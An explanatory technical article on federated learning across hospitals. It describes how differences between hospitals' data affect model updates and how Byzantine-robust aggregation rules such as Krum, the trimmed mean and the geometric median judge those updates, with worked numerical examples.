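# Differences between hospitals' data in federated learning, and the reliability of defences that compare updates

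## Training one model across several hospitals

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their holders. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called its update. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, and banks and hospitals began using it later. In medicine, the model might grade mammograms, outline a tumour on a scan, or estimate a patient's risk of death.

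Hospitals turn to federated learning mostly to train on more patients' records. The United States had over two million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, saw only about a tenth of them (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*). For a rare disease, no single hospital may see enough patients to train an accurate model. Pooling everyone's records would help, but it requires many data-sharing agreements, puts the whole cost of storage and computing in one place, and gives an intruder a single target, whereas federated learning leaves the records where they are.

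The people running the server cannot see the patient data behind an update, so they have to detect faulty or malicious updates from the updates themselves. They usually do this by comparing each hospital's update with the others. This is difficult because honest hospitals' updates also differ from one another, sometimes by a lot.

### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. In federated learning this happens in rounds:

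1. The server sends the current model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains that model on its own records. It takes a small batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats this with further batches.
3. Each hospital returns its update, meaning the parameters it ended with minus the parameters it started with. Some systems return the whole retrained model, which comes to the same thing, because the server knows the starting point.
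4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old model, and begins the next round.

Step 4 is federated averaging. Write w for the old parameters, w′ for the new ones, n for the number of hospitals and Δᵢ for the update from hospital i. The version without weights is

w′ = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here a hospital with 50 patients counts as much as one with 5,000. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by its share of the data instead. If hospital i holds mᵢ records, its weight is pᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ), and

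w′ = w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ

The weighted version has a simple justification when each hospital computes a single gradient over all its records and takes one step. The weighted average of those gradients equals the gradient over all the hospitals' records combined, so the round has the same effect as one step of ordinary training on pooled data.

When hospitals take many training steps between averages, which greatly reduces communication, the equality no longer holds, and the case for averaging rests on experiments. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images and then averaged their parameters. The average performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server sends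 every hospital the same model at the start of each round. However, both samples were random draws from one collection of images, which is an easier case than hospitals whose data differ.

To see what the weights do, suppose five honest hospitals, A to E, train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The example follows the update to one of the model's parameters. E is a small specialist centre whose patients differ from those of the other four.

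| Hospital | Records | Update to one parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.9 |
| B | 300 | 1.0 |
| C | 150 | 1.1 |
| D | 100 | 1.2 |
| E | 50 | 3.0 |

The plain average is 1.44. Weighting by records lowers it to about 1.10, because E's weight falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Weighting by records fits the model to the typical patient in the federation, but it also gives the largest hospital most of the influence, so neither average is simply the right one.

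Real federations can be far more lopsided than this. In *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, Denissen, Laton and colleagues (2026) linked centres in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague to predict from brain scans how patients with multiple sclerosis would score on a test of mental speed. The centres held 96, 756 and 2,424 images respectively. In each round, the server picked two of the three retrained models and averaged them, weighting each by its sample size. When it picked Brussels and Prague, the Brussels model had about 4 per cent of the weight, going by the image counts.

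### A few hospitals or millions of phones

Researchers distinguish cross-device training, which runs on huge numbers of phones or similar devices, from cross-silo training, which runs among a few known institutions. Hospitals are the standard example of cross-silo training. The contrast below follows the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The dataset sizes come from *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of medical datasets for cross-silo research.

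| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Typically 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Does the server know who they are? | Yes, it can address each one | No, it uses no client identifiers |
| Data per client | Medium to large | Small |
| Participation | Can join every round | Usually joins once |

Hospitals can take part in federated learning more reliably than phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which a device can train only when it is idle, has suitable power and is on an unmetered connection, and many devices drop out before they finish. Hospitals have stable connections and proper computers, so the same few can take part in every round.

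Cyffers and colleagues put the normal cross-silo range at 2 to 50 clients, but the seven medical federations in FLamby have only two to six each. One dataset divides its lung scans into clients by scanner manufacturer rather than by site, and another divides its breast cancer records by region. Clients' datasets are not always medium to large, either. In the kidney tumour dataset, each of the six clients holds between 12 and 30 scans. In the skin lesion dataset, one of the six centres holds more than half of the 23,247 images (12,413).

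Having few clients makes the model easier to defend in some ways and harder in others. The server can keep a history for each hospital, and staff can call a hospital if something looks odd. But in a federation of five hospitals, one bad client is a fifth of the participants. Avent and colleagues note that an adversary controlling a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous impact in a cross-silo federation, where it may also be able to attack in every round. There is also a statistical problem, because a hospital with unusual patients may be the only one of its kind among five, while an unusual phone among thousands probably has others like it.

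Another difference is that large phone systems often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update to the server. This protects privacy but leaves the server with no individual updates to compare. A defence that compares updates therefore generally needs a server with access to each hospital's update, or a cryptographic substitute that requires more computation.

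### How a hospital comes to send a bad update

Much of what can go wrong is accidental. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment and label-mapping errors. In a label-mapping error, four hospitals might code a malignant tumour as 1 and a benign one as 0, while a fifth does the reverse. The fifth hospital's records are all correct by its own convention, but they train the shared model to give the opposite answer. A miscalibrated scanner may shift the brightness of every image a hospital produces, so that the local model learns to correct for a difference that no other hospital has. Avent and colleagues also mention bugs in the software that prepares the data, such as one that inverts pixels. The server can't detect these bugs directly because it never sees an image.

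*Towards generalizable Federated Learning in medical imaging* (Tzortzis, Gutierrez-Torre and colleagues, 2025) reports several problems of this sort in a working federation, which used data from Greece and Serbia to train a model to grade mammograms. The first federated attempt did poorly, so the team consulted the hospitals' doctors and found 11 patients with incorrect scans, 6 with breast implants, images with text labels or surgical clips in them, and very different ranges of pixel intensity at the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The artefacts had done no harm in training on pooled data, which had more examples of each kind of odd image. They did serious harm in federated training, and the hospital with the more varied images fared worse.

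In that case, the project happened to hold a pooled copy of the data in the cloud, so the team could check the federated result against it. Most federations exist because nobody has such a copy. The list also mixes errors, such as incorrect scans, with ordinary differences between patients, such as women having implants or surgical clips.

Hospitals' contributions can also be corrupted deliberately. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, regard insiders as the main route. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, records personnel and data analysts all handle training data in their jobs and could insert altered records without special privileges. An intruder who takes over a hospital's server can change the update itself. In one of their scenarios, a compromised hospital trains a shared pathology model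 to misclassify rare cancers. These scenarios are projections from laboratory attacks, not documented incidents, so the evidence that hospitals will face such attacks is weaker than the evidence that they will make honest mistakes.

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data or updates to damage or steer a model. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, divide it by where the attacker intervenes. Data poisoning manipulates the records, for instance by flipping labels, and normal training then carries the damage into the update. Model poisoning tampers with the learning process or the update directly. In a sense, model poisoning includes data poisoning, because manipulated records reach the server only as an update, and an attacker who controls the update could send the same one directly. The attacker may aim to make the model worse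 overall, or to make it fail on a chosen kind of case while it performs normally on the rest.

Researchers who design defences usually set these distinctions aside and assume the worst. A Byzantine client is one that may send any update at all, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from distributed computing, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) brought it to the training of models on many machines in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. In that paper, Byzantine machines have access to every other machine's update before they choose their own, and they can work together. The paper assumes that the central server is reliable. This assumption is hard to avoid, since an attacker who controls the server can rewrite the model outright. The broad definition is useful because a defence that withstands any update covers both a hospital with reversed labels and a hospital with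 an intruder, without having to identify the cause.

### Why one update is enough, and what defences assume

Plain averaging offers no protection against a Byzantine client. In the example, hospitals A, B and C send updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. If C sends 100 instead, the average becomes 101.9 / 3, or about 34. If C sends a million, the average is above 333,000. If C knows the other two updates, it can choose the average. To make it −50, for example, C sends −151.9, because (0.9 + 1.0 − 151.9) / 3 = −50.

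Blanchard and colleagues proved the general result that a single Byzantine client can make the weighted average equal any value it chooses, whatever fixed, nonzero weights the server uses. The client works out what the others contribute, subtracts that from its target, and divides by its own weight. Weighting by records therefore doesn't help. Hospital E, with 5 per cent of the weight in the five-hospital example, only has to send a more extreme value, about −1,019, to bring the weighted average to −50. A client that can't see the others' updates can't hit an exact target, but it can still push the average as far as it wants.

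The server therefore needs a way to limit updates that look wrong. Update-based defences do this by examining the updates, usually by comparing them with one another. They rely on the assumption that honest updates are similar, so an update far from the rest is suspicious.

This premise is often expressed mathematically as the assumption that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every record is drawn separately from the same source. Two hospitals with i.i.d. data would differ only by chance, and their average gradients would come closer together as they collected more records. Data are non-i.i.d. across clients when the source itself differs from one client to the next. Collecting more records then gives a more accurate measure of the gap between the clients' average gradients but doesn't close it. Blanchard and colleagues assumed the i.i.d. case, in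 which honest machines send independent estimates scattered around the same true gradient. They also listed biases in how the data are spread over the machines among the practical causes of Byzantine failure. An engineer can fix such biases in a data centre by shuffling the data, but among hospitals they are normal.

The premise holds less well for hospitals. *Federated Learning in Endodontics* (2026) notes that their patients, imaging methods, device calibration and clinical workflows all differ. These differences affect the updates even when every hospital trains honestly. With so few hospitals, the server also has little evidence of how much difference is normal. E's update of 3.0 is honest, but an attacker could have sent the same number.

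## How hospitals' data differ, and what that does to their updates

An honest hospital's update can lie far from the others because of the patients it treats, the equipment it uses, the way its doctors label cases, or the number of records it holds. To separate these causes, write x for what the model receives about a patient, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a list of test results, and y for the label it has to predict, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Three distributions can then differ between hospitals:

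- p(y), how common each label is. For a disease, this is its prevalence.
- p(x), which inputs occur. This depends on the patients and on the equipment.
- p(y | x), how likely each label is for a patient with given inputs. This depends, among other things, on how the hospital labels or treats its patients.

If any of these differs, the data are non-i.i.d. Dataset size is a separate matter, because two hospitals can see the same kind of patients and label them the same way but hold very different numbers of records.

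### Disease prevalence

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent at a network in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients who are hard to move, and nearly all the portable X-rays with a known department came from inpatient wards.

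Patients' ages also differed, averaging 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. The Indiana labels came from curators who read the written reports, while the NIH and Mount Sinai labels came from two different language-processing programs applied to the reports, so some of the gap in pneumonia rates may come from the labelling. The images differed so much that a model could identify the source hospital system for over 99.9 per cent of X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai.

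### Patients and equipment

A cleaner example of a difference in p(x) comes from Camelyon16, a collection of lymph node slides from women with breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals. Laboratories stain tissue before they scan it, and stains and scanners vary. Ogier du Terrail, Cyffers and colleagues, who built the FLamby benchmark, found that the two hospitals' slides had strongly different colours. They also compared the gap between the hospitals with the gap between two groups of the same sizes, made by shuffling the slides at random. By that test, the images differed greatly, but the mix of tumour and non-tumour labels didn't differ.

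In *Federated Learning for Breast Density Classification*, Roth, Chang and colleagues (2020) set up a working federation of seven clinical institutions to grade breast density on mammograms. Equipment also varied among these institutions, which had different detectors and image resolutions, and the spread of pixel brightness varied markedly from site to site.

*When To Adapt?* (2026) separates differences of style, such as scanner hardware, contrast and noise, from differences of content, such as anatomy and the form a disease takes. The distinction matters in practice because software can adjust an image's contrast but can't change which patients a hospital treats. Public chest X-ray collections differ in both ways. For example, one holds images from intensive care in Boston, while another holds images of both inpatients and outpatients at Stanford. The direction of the X-ray beam also matters,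 so *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared only images taken with the beam passing from back to front.

Some medical federations are less varied. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues found that the six clients in their kidney tumour dataset differed no more from one another than random groups would. But each client had so few scans that small differences would be hard to detect.

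### Labelling and treatment

Doctors classify breast density into four categories, from (a), fatty, to (d), extremely dense. Categories (b) and (c) are usually the most common, but one of the seven institutions in the study by Roth and colleagues had almost no images in category (b), because its clinical protocol required different labelling. A model trained there would learn to predict (b) very rarely, although other hospitals use it often.

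Individual doctors differ too. *Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* describes a comparison of 83 radiologists, in which the share of patients' mammograms that each judged to be dense ranged from 6.3 to 84.5 per cent. Some of that range must reflect different patients, so repeat examinations of the same women give a fairer comparison. Between examinations, 10 per cent of women moved between dense and non-dense when the same radiologist read both, compared with 17.2 per cent when a different radiologist read the second.

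Differences in labels may matter even more than differences in images. Models trained on one chest X-ray collection often do worse on another. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, attributed this to a shift in the labels rather than the images.

Treatment affects p(y | x) when the label is an outcome. If y records whether a patient died within a year, a hospital with a better treatment will have fewer deaths among otherwise identical patients. Good evidence of this is harder to find in the federated datasets. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues compared breast cancer survival between six regions and reported significant differences between some of them, but only 2 of the 15 pairs met their 10 per cent threshold. Chance alone would produce about that many, and even a real difference could come from the patients instead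 of their treatment.

Prevalence also affects p(y | x). Suppose a particular shadow on an X-ray is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. At a hospital where 5 per cent of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has about a 17 per cent chance of having pneumonia. Where 40 per cent have pneumonia, the chance is about 73 per cent. The right prediction for the same image therefore differs between the two hospitals, even though the disease looks the same and the doctors label it in the same way.

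### Dataset size

The skin lesion dataset in FLamby has 9,930 training images at its largest client and 351 at its smallest, or 53.4 and 1.9 per cent of the total by Malkani's count. The smallest client's images come from one of three imaging systems that the Medical University of Vienna used over the years, so it isn't a separate hospital. The clients in the breast density federation are separate from one another, and each has between 4,021 and 44,115 training images.

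Hospitals that differ in size often differ in other ways too. In FLamby's heart disease data, the Swiss hospital is the smallest of four, with 30 training patients compared with Cleveland's 199. It also specialises in major heart disease, and Ogier du Terrail and colleagues found that its data were distinct from those of the other three.

### From prevalence to a push

The effect of prevalence on an update is easiest to see in a model that ignores x. The model has a single parameter, an intercept b, and predicts the same probability of disease, q, for everyone:

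q = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

Raising b raises q. Let y be 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it. The usual loss for one record is

loss = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

To find the gradient, multiply two derivatives. The loss changes with q at the rate (q − y) / (q(1 − q)), and q changes with b at the rate q(1 − q). The product is simply q − y. The average of y over a hospital's records is its prevalence p, so the hospital's gradient is q − p. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so the hospital pushes b by an amount proportional to

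p − q

A hospital with more disease than the model predicts pushes the prediction up, and one with less pushes it down.

Suppose the model currently predicts q = 0.10. Hospitals A to E now hold equal numbers of records, and E is a referral centre, to which other hospitals send suspected cases.

| Hospital | Prevalence p | Push p − q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 |
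| D | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| E | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | +0.05 |

The correct average is +0.05, because 15 per cent of all the patients have the disease and the model predicts 10 per cent. E's push is 15 times as large as D's, although E's records are all accurate. The other four hospitals' pushes average −0.0125, so without E the model would move slightly in the wrong direction for the five hospitals' patients as a whole.

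A hospital can keep its prevalence from affecting its update by choosing which records to train on. Roth and colleagues drew training batches in which all four density categories were equally common. If the five hospitals balanced sick and healthy patients in the same way, each would behave as if p were 0.5, and all five would push by the same +0.40. But the model would greatly overestimate how common the disease is unless someone corrected its predictions afterwards.

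### How the other differences reach the update

A more realistic model also has weights, which multiply the inputs. Take a logistic model with a single input x, such as the brightness of one patch of lung, and let v be its weight:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + vx)))

By the same calculation as before, a hospital pushes v by the average of (y − q)x over its records. The input is now a factor in the push, and this is how scanners and stains get into the update. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sick, x is 2 for sick patients and 1 for healthy ones, and the untrained model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The push on v is

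½ × 0.5 × 2 + ½ × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.25

A second hospital has identical patients, but its scanner records every brightness at twice the value. The model makes the same errors, but the push doubles to 0.50. An image has many thousands of inputs, and a stain that strengthens only the reds mostly changes the pushes on weights that respond to red.

Labelling practice can reverse a push. Suppose two hospitals have the same borderline mammogram, for which x is 1 and the model predicts a 0.5 chance of dense tissue. A hospital that labels it dense pushes v by +0.5, and one that labels it non-dense pushes v by −0.5. This conflict is harder to resolve than a difference between scanners. A flexible model can learn to classify both bright and dark images correctly, but it can't make two different predictions for the same image. If the model can also identify which hospital an image came from, as Zech and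 colleagues' model could with chest X-rays, it can learn each hospital's labelling convention.

A small dataset adds chance to all of this. If a hospital has m randomly chosen patients and the true prevalence is p, the prevalence in its records typically misses p by about

√(p(1 − p) / m)

With p = 0.10 and 30 patients, the standard error is 0.055, which is more than the difference between hospital A and the model in the example. With 9,930 patients, it is 0.003. A small hospital with typical patients can therefore send an unusual update by chance.

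### Local training enlarges the gaps

The pushes so far are for a single training step. Each hospital starts every later step in the round from its own partly trained model, and the hospitals' models move further apart as they train. Researchers call this client drift or local drift. In the five-hospital example, with a step size of 1, the gap between A's and E's models is 0.35 after one step and about 1.97 after ten.

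If each hospital trained until it could improve no further, its b would reach log(p / (1 − p)), the value that predicts its own prevalence. Starting from q = 0.10, hospitals A to E would change b by −0.75, −0.25, 0, +0.20 and +1.79. The average change is +0.20, which gives a model that predicts a prevalence of about 12 per cent instead of the correct 15 per cent.

Further rounds wouldn't help, because each hospital would return to its own value of b wherever it started. With enough local training, plain averaging gets the wrong answer even when every hospital is honest. Real systems stop local training much earlier, so the error is smaller, but Ogier du Terrail and colleagues note that federated averaging is known to become more sensitive to differences between clients as the number of local steps grows.

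In many federations, each hospital makes one full pass through its records per round, so hospitals with more data take more training steps. With batches of 32, a pass takes about 310 steps on 9,930 images and 11 on 351. Roth and colleagues used this arrangement, so their largest client took about 1,379 steps per round and their smallest about 126. The largest client had more opportunity to move away from the shared model, and it also had more weight in the average.

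The alternative is to give every client the same number of steps, which Ogier du Terrail and colleagues set at 100. With batches of 32, a client with 351 images goes through them about nine times per round, while a client with 9,930 uses about a third of its images. This removes one reason for large hospitals to send larger updates, but it lets small hospitals' models fit the peculiarities of a few images more closely. It isn't obvious in advance whether the updates from large or small hospitals will stand out, and Malkani found that this varies from one medical dataset to another.

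### Length and direction

An update to a model is a vector, and two vectors can differ in length, in direction or in both. In a model with two parameters, the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, but the second is twice as long. The updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but are at right angles. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare directions, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It is not affected by length. Ordinary distance depends on both length and direction. For example, (3, 4) is 5 units from (6, 8) and about 7.1 units from (4, −3).

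The number of local steps, the step size and the scale of the inputs mainly affect an update's length, while differences in labels and in the mix of diseases mainly affect its direction. Training for longer also turns the update towards the model that best suits the hospital's own patients. The distinction is still useful because a server can rescale a long update to a normal length but can't tell from the length whether the direction is right.

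The direction of a hospital's update depends especially strongly on which diseases are missing from its data. According to Malkani, several centres in the skin lesion data have no examples of some rare lesions. If a model chooses between three lesion types and gives each a probability of one third, a hospital with only the first type pushes the three intercepts by (+⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and a hospital with only the second pushes them by (−⅓, +⅔, −⅓). These updates are equally long, but their cosine similarity is −0.5, so they point in partly opposite directions. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, describe this as a basic problem for defences, because the gradients of clients that see only some of the classes legitimately point in different directions.

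It is also a problem for training when there is no attacker. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, conclude that uneven labels slow training mainly because they misalign the clients' gradients and make them more variable. In one set of results they cite, models for recognising handwritten digits reached at least 93.8 per cent accuracy after 100 rounds with i.i.d. data, but accuracy was as low as 71.6 per cent when each client had at most two of the ten digits.

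### Measuring the disagreement

Any guarantee for a defence has to assume some limit on how much honest hospitals disagree. The standard measure is gradient dissimilarity, the average squared distance between honest hospitals' gradients and their mean. Write w for the model's parameters, h for the number of honest hospitals, gᵢ(w) for the gradient of hospital i, and g(w) for the average of those h gradients. The simplest assumption is that a single number G² limits the dissimilarity for every possible w:

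(1/h) × Σ ‖gᵢ(w) − g(w)‖² ≤ G²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the sum runs over the honest hospitals. Some papers write ζ² instead of G².

In the five-hospital example, the pushes can be used in place of the gradients, because reversing every sign leaves the distances unchanged. The average push is +0.05, and the hospitals differ from it by −0.10, −0.07, −0.05, −0.03 and +0.25. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0808, and dividing by five gives a dissimilarity of about 0.016. E contributes more than three quarters of the total. Without E, the dissimilarity among the other four would be about 0.0007.

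The figure of 0.016 stays the same throughout training because a change in q shifts all five pushes equally, so the hospitals' pushes don't get closer together as the model improves. At the best shared prediction, q = 0.15, the average push is zero, but A's push is still −0.10 and E's is +0.25.

The dissimilarity has no fixed limit for many other models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two clients, each with one data point, and a model that multiplies the input by a single parameter w to make its prediction. The loss is half the squared error. The first client's input is 1 and its correct answer is 0, so its gradient is w. The second client's input is 0 and its correct answer is 1. Changing w can't affect that prediction, so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is w/2 and each client's gradient is w/2 away from it,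 so the dissimilarity is w²/4. This grows without limit as w does, so no value of G² is large enough.

Allouah and colleagues therefore use a second assumption, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the disagreement grow with the average gradient:

(1/h) × Σ ‖gᵢ(w) − g(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖g(w)‖²

The two-client example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1, because the squared average gradient is also w²/4. Setting B = 0 recovers the fixed limit. Roughly, B describes how fast the disagreement grows as the model gets further from a good solution, and G describes the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. The proved limits on what any defence can do depend on both numbers.

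These definitions are convenient for proofs but harder to use in a hospital. The server can't calculate the dissimilarity of the honest hospitals without knowing which ones are honest. A single average also doesn't show whether one hospital is very unusual or all of them are moderately different. The definitions compare gradients at the same model, while the server receives updates after local training. If the five hospitals trained until they could improve no further, the variance of their updates would be about 0.73, roughly 45 times the 0.016 found for a single step of size 1.

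### Simulated differences

Real medical data from several hospitals are scarce, so most experiments take one public collection, often of everyday photographs, and divide it among simulated clients. The usual method draws each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. A parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. A very large α gives every client nearly the same mix, while an α close to zero leaves clients with almost no labels in common (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, *Federated Dataset Simulation*, 2026). Values of 0.1 to 0.5 generally produce clients with highly skewed data, according to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026).

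For a single disease, it is possible to work out how extreme those values are. If the overall prevalence is π, prevalences generated in this way vary between clients with a variance of

π(1 − π) / (α + 1)

In the five-hospital example, π is 0.15, and an α of about 7 gives the same variance as the hospitals have, 0.016. An α between 0.1 and 0.5 gives five to seven times as much. Even the three hospital systems in the pneumonia study, with prevalences of 34.2, 1.2 and 1.0 per cent, have a variance of about 0.024. An α of 0.5 would give 0.071 at the same average prevalence. By this measure, common simulations exaggerate differences in prevalence.

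The method changes only p(y), the share of each class in a client's data, so it doesn't simulate differences in equipment or labelling practice. It needs one label per image, which rules out tasks such as outlining a tumour. *Self-Supervised Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity for Label-Scarce Diatom Classification* (2026) points out that α controls both how many clients have a given class and how much the number of classes varies from client to client. A researcher therefore can't adjust α to place one rare disease at a single hospital while giving every hospital all the common diseases.

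Strong differences between clients' labels don't guarantee strong differences between their images. Siomos and colleagues divided a collection of photographs among five clients, once by label with α = 0.1 and once by grouping images with similar features in a pretrained model, though these groups aren't hospitals either. The clients' label mixes differed about equally in both splits, but their images differed much more in the second. It scored 111 on a standard measure of visual difference, compared with 29 for the label split and 3 for a random split. Some researchers make clients differ by adding noise to images or rotating them, but Siomos and colleagues argue that this usually makes training only slightly harder, because a model easily learns to ignore such changes.

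Real hospitals also differ in several ways at once. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues ranked the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH only by which hospital system they came from. This ranking scored 0.861 at separating pneumonia from other cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises the hospital from the image can therefore appear good at recognising pneumonia. A Dirichlet split of one hospital's X-rays could reproduce the gap in prevalence, but the images would contain no clue to which simulated hospital they belonged to.

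## How a server judges updates by comparing them

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a calculation that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates. Common rules compare the values of single parameters, the distances between whole updates, or the updates' lengths or directions. In the example of the five hospitals with different disease rates, the updates to the model's intercept were −0.05, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and +0.30, and the correct average is +0.05. All five hospitals are honest, but the server doesn't have that information. Suppose it is set to allow for one Byzantine client (f = 1).

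### One parameter at a time

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes each parameter separately, sorts the n values it has received, and keeps the middle one. If n is even, it averages the middle two. For the five pushes, the median is 0.

For the trimmed mean, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. Here it drops −0.05 and +0.30, and the remaining values, −0.02, 0 and +0.02, again average 0. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, express the amount trimmed as a fraction β, which the server must choose in advance. With five hospitals, β = 0.2 removes one value from each end.

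In both rules, an anomaly is an extreme value of one parameter. The trimmed mean discards 2f values for each parameter, even when nothing is wrong. A real model may have millions of parameters, and a hospital's values can be extreme for some and ordinary for the rest, so the hospital usually loses only part of its update.

Yin and colleagues proved that both rules work well when every machine draws its data from the same source. In that case, the error shrinks as each machine collects more data. In the five-hospital example, the error wouldn't shrink, because even with a million patients at each hospital, the median push would still be 0 and the average +0.05.

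### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. The server gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

The server then uses only the update with the lowest score. With n = 5 and f = 1, each hospital has two neighbours.

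| Hospital | Push | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | B, C | 0.0034 |
| B | −0.02 | C, A | 0.0013 |
| C | 0 | B, D | 0.0008 |
| D | +0.02 | C, B | 0.0020 |
| E | +0.30 | D, C | 0.1684 |

C wins, so Krum returns 0. E's score is about 210 times as high as C's, although nothing is wrong with E's data.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat a seemingly simpler rule, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose A to D are honest and two attackers join them. One attacker sends 60, which moves the average of the six updates far from the honest ones. The other sends 11.99, which is exactly that average. The average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks 11.99. Krum prevents this by leaving the most distant updates out of each update's score.

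Krum's original guarantee doesn't cover the five-hospital example. It assumes i.i.d. data and requires the honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the true gradient. For n = 5 and f = 1, Blanchard and colleagues' formula limits the typical distance from the true gradient to about 24 per cent of its length. In the example, the typical distance from the average is 0.127, about two and a half times the average push.

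Researchers also differ in how they count Krum's neighbours, which can change the result. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) include an update among its own n − f nearest neighbours, which leaves three others when n = 5. Using squared distances to three others, B has the lowest score at 0.0029, compared with 0.0033 for C. Krum then returns −0.02, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

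Multi-Krum uses Krum's scores but averages the m updates with the lowest scores. A common choice is m = n − f, which removes the f updates with the highest scores. In the example, the server averages A, B, C and D and gets −0.0125. This is worse than Krum's answer because the four remaining hospitals have less disease than the model predicts. Practitioners still generally prefer Multi-Krum because averaging several updates makes training less noisy. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof of its robustness.

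All rules based on distance have a weakness in large models. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.01 on each of a million parameters. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker could copy one of these updates and change a single parameter by 10, and the result would be no further from the copied update than the other honest update is. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault showed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that this leeway grows with the number of parameters, and proposed Bulyan to reduce it.

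*FedGraM* (2025) describes Bulyan as working in two stages. First, the server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update into a separate set, until the set holds n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With seven hospitals and f = 1, the server selects five updates and averages three values per parameter, so each average leaves out the values from four hospitals. These counts also vary between papers. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server selects n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values per parameter, which leaves only one value in the same seven-hospital example.

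### The point closest to all the updates

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

minimise Σ ‖z − Δᵢ‖

The geometric median minimises the total distance to the updates. Minimising the total squared distance would give the plain average instead. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. The total distance from the five updates to the median, 0, is 0.39, compared with 0.50 to the average, +0.05.

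The geometric median has no direct formula for models with more parameters, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) uses a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm. The server starts with a guess, weights each update by one divided by its distance from the guess, and takes the weighted average as its next guess. If the first guess is +0.05, E is 0.25 away and D is only 0.03 away. E's weight falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, D's rises to about 41 per cent, and the new guess is +0.013. Further steps give +0.010 and then +0.006. *FedSECA* (2024) used three steps in its experiments, so the server may stop a little short of the true geometric median. Smoothing sets a minimum distance, because an update's weight would otherwise become infinite when the guess lands on it.

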